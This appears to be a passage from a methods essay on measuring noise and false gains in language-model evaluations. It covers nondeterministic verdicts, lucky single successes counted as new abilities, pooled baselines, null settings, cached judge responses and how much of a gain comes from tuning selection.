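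Gan and colleagues relied on greedy decoding to make their outputs deterministic. If 7.5% of verdicts changed in their setup too, seven or eight would change in a 100-prompt test, which is more than the five-success difference between nudging and BlendIn. The changes would partly cancel out, and the rate could be quite different with other models and software, but the rate would be worth measuring.

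Xu and colleagues also examined a popular measure of new ability. It takes the problems that a model failed in every attempt before training (128 attempts here) and counts how many the trained model solves at least once. When they applied it to the unchanged model, 7 of 25 competition problems counted as newly solved, each because of a single lucky success.

Requiring two successes instead of one brought that rate down to zero in the one noisy comparison the researchers used to set the rule. They had 11 separate evaluations of the unchanged model, which gave 110 ordered before-and-after comparisons. Across all 110, the stricter rule still found false gains at a rate of 0.058, so its apparent success was partly luck.

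Their final method pools all 11 evaluations into one baseline and tests each problem separately, with a correction for the number of tests. It detected no gains in unchanged models kept out of the baseline. When a model was trained on a stronger model's answers, the method detected gains on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved. For self-training, it detected gains on at most two. A baseline measured this way can therefore support a claim of improvement as well as undermine one.

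Model combination has its own null settings, such as nudging with a threshold of 0 or proxy-tuning with a weight of 0, which leave only the large base model. Researchers can run such a system several times through the whole pipeline, including the answer extractor and the judge, and compare the runs. The judge must score each run afresh. Anand found that a server had returned stored responses for 99.8% of the repeated ratings, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

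Researchers can also use a null to measure the effect of tuning. If the new method was tried with five settings, they can run the unchanged baseline five times and subtract its average score from its best. With greedy decoding the runs may differ very little, so they should also use different random samples of the questions, choosing the best run on one sample and scoring it on another. The drop in score estimates how much of a reported gain could come from choosing the best setting after seeing the results.
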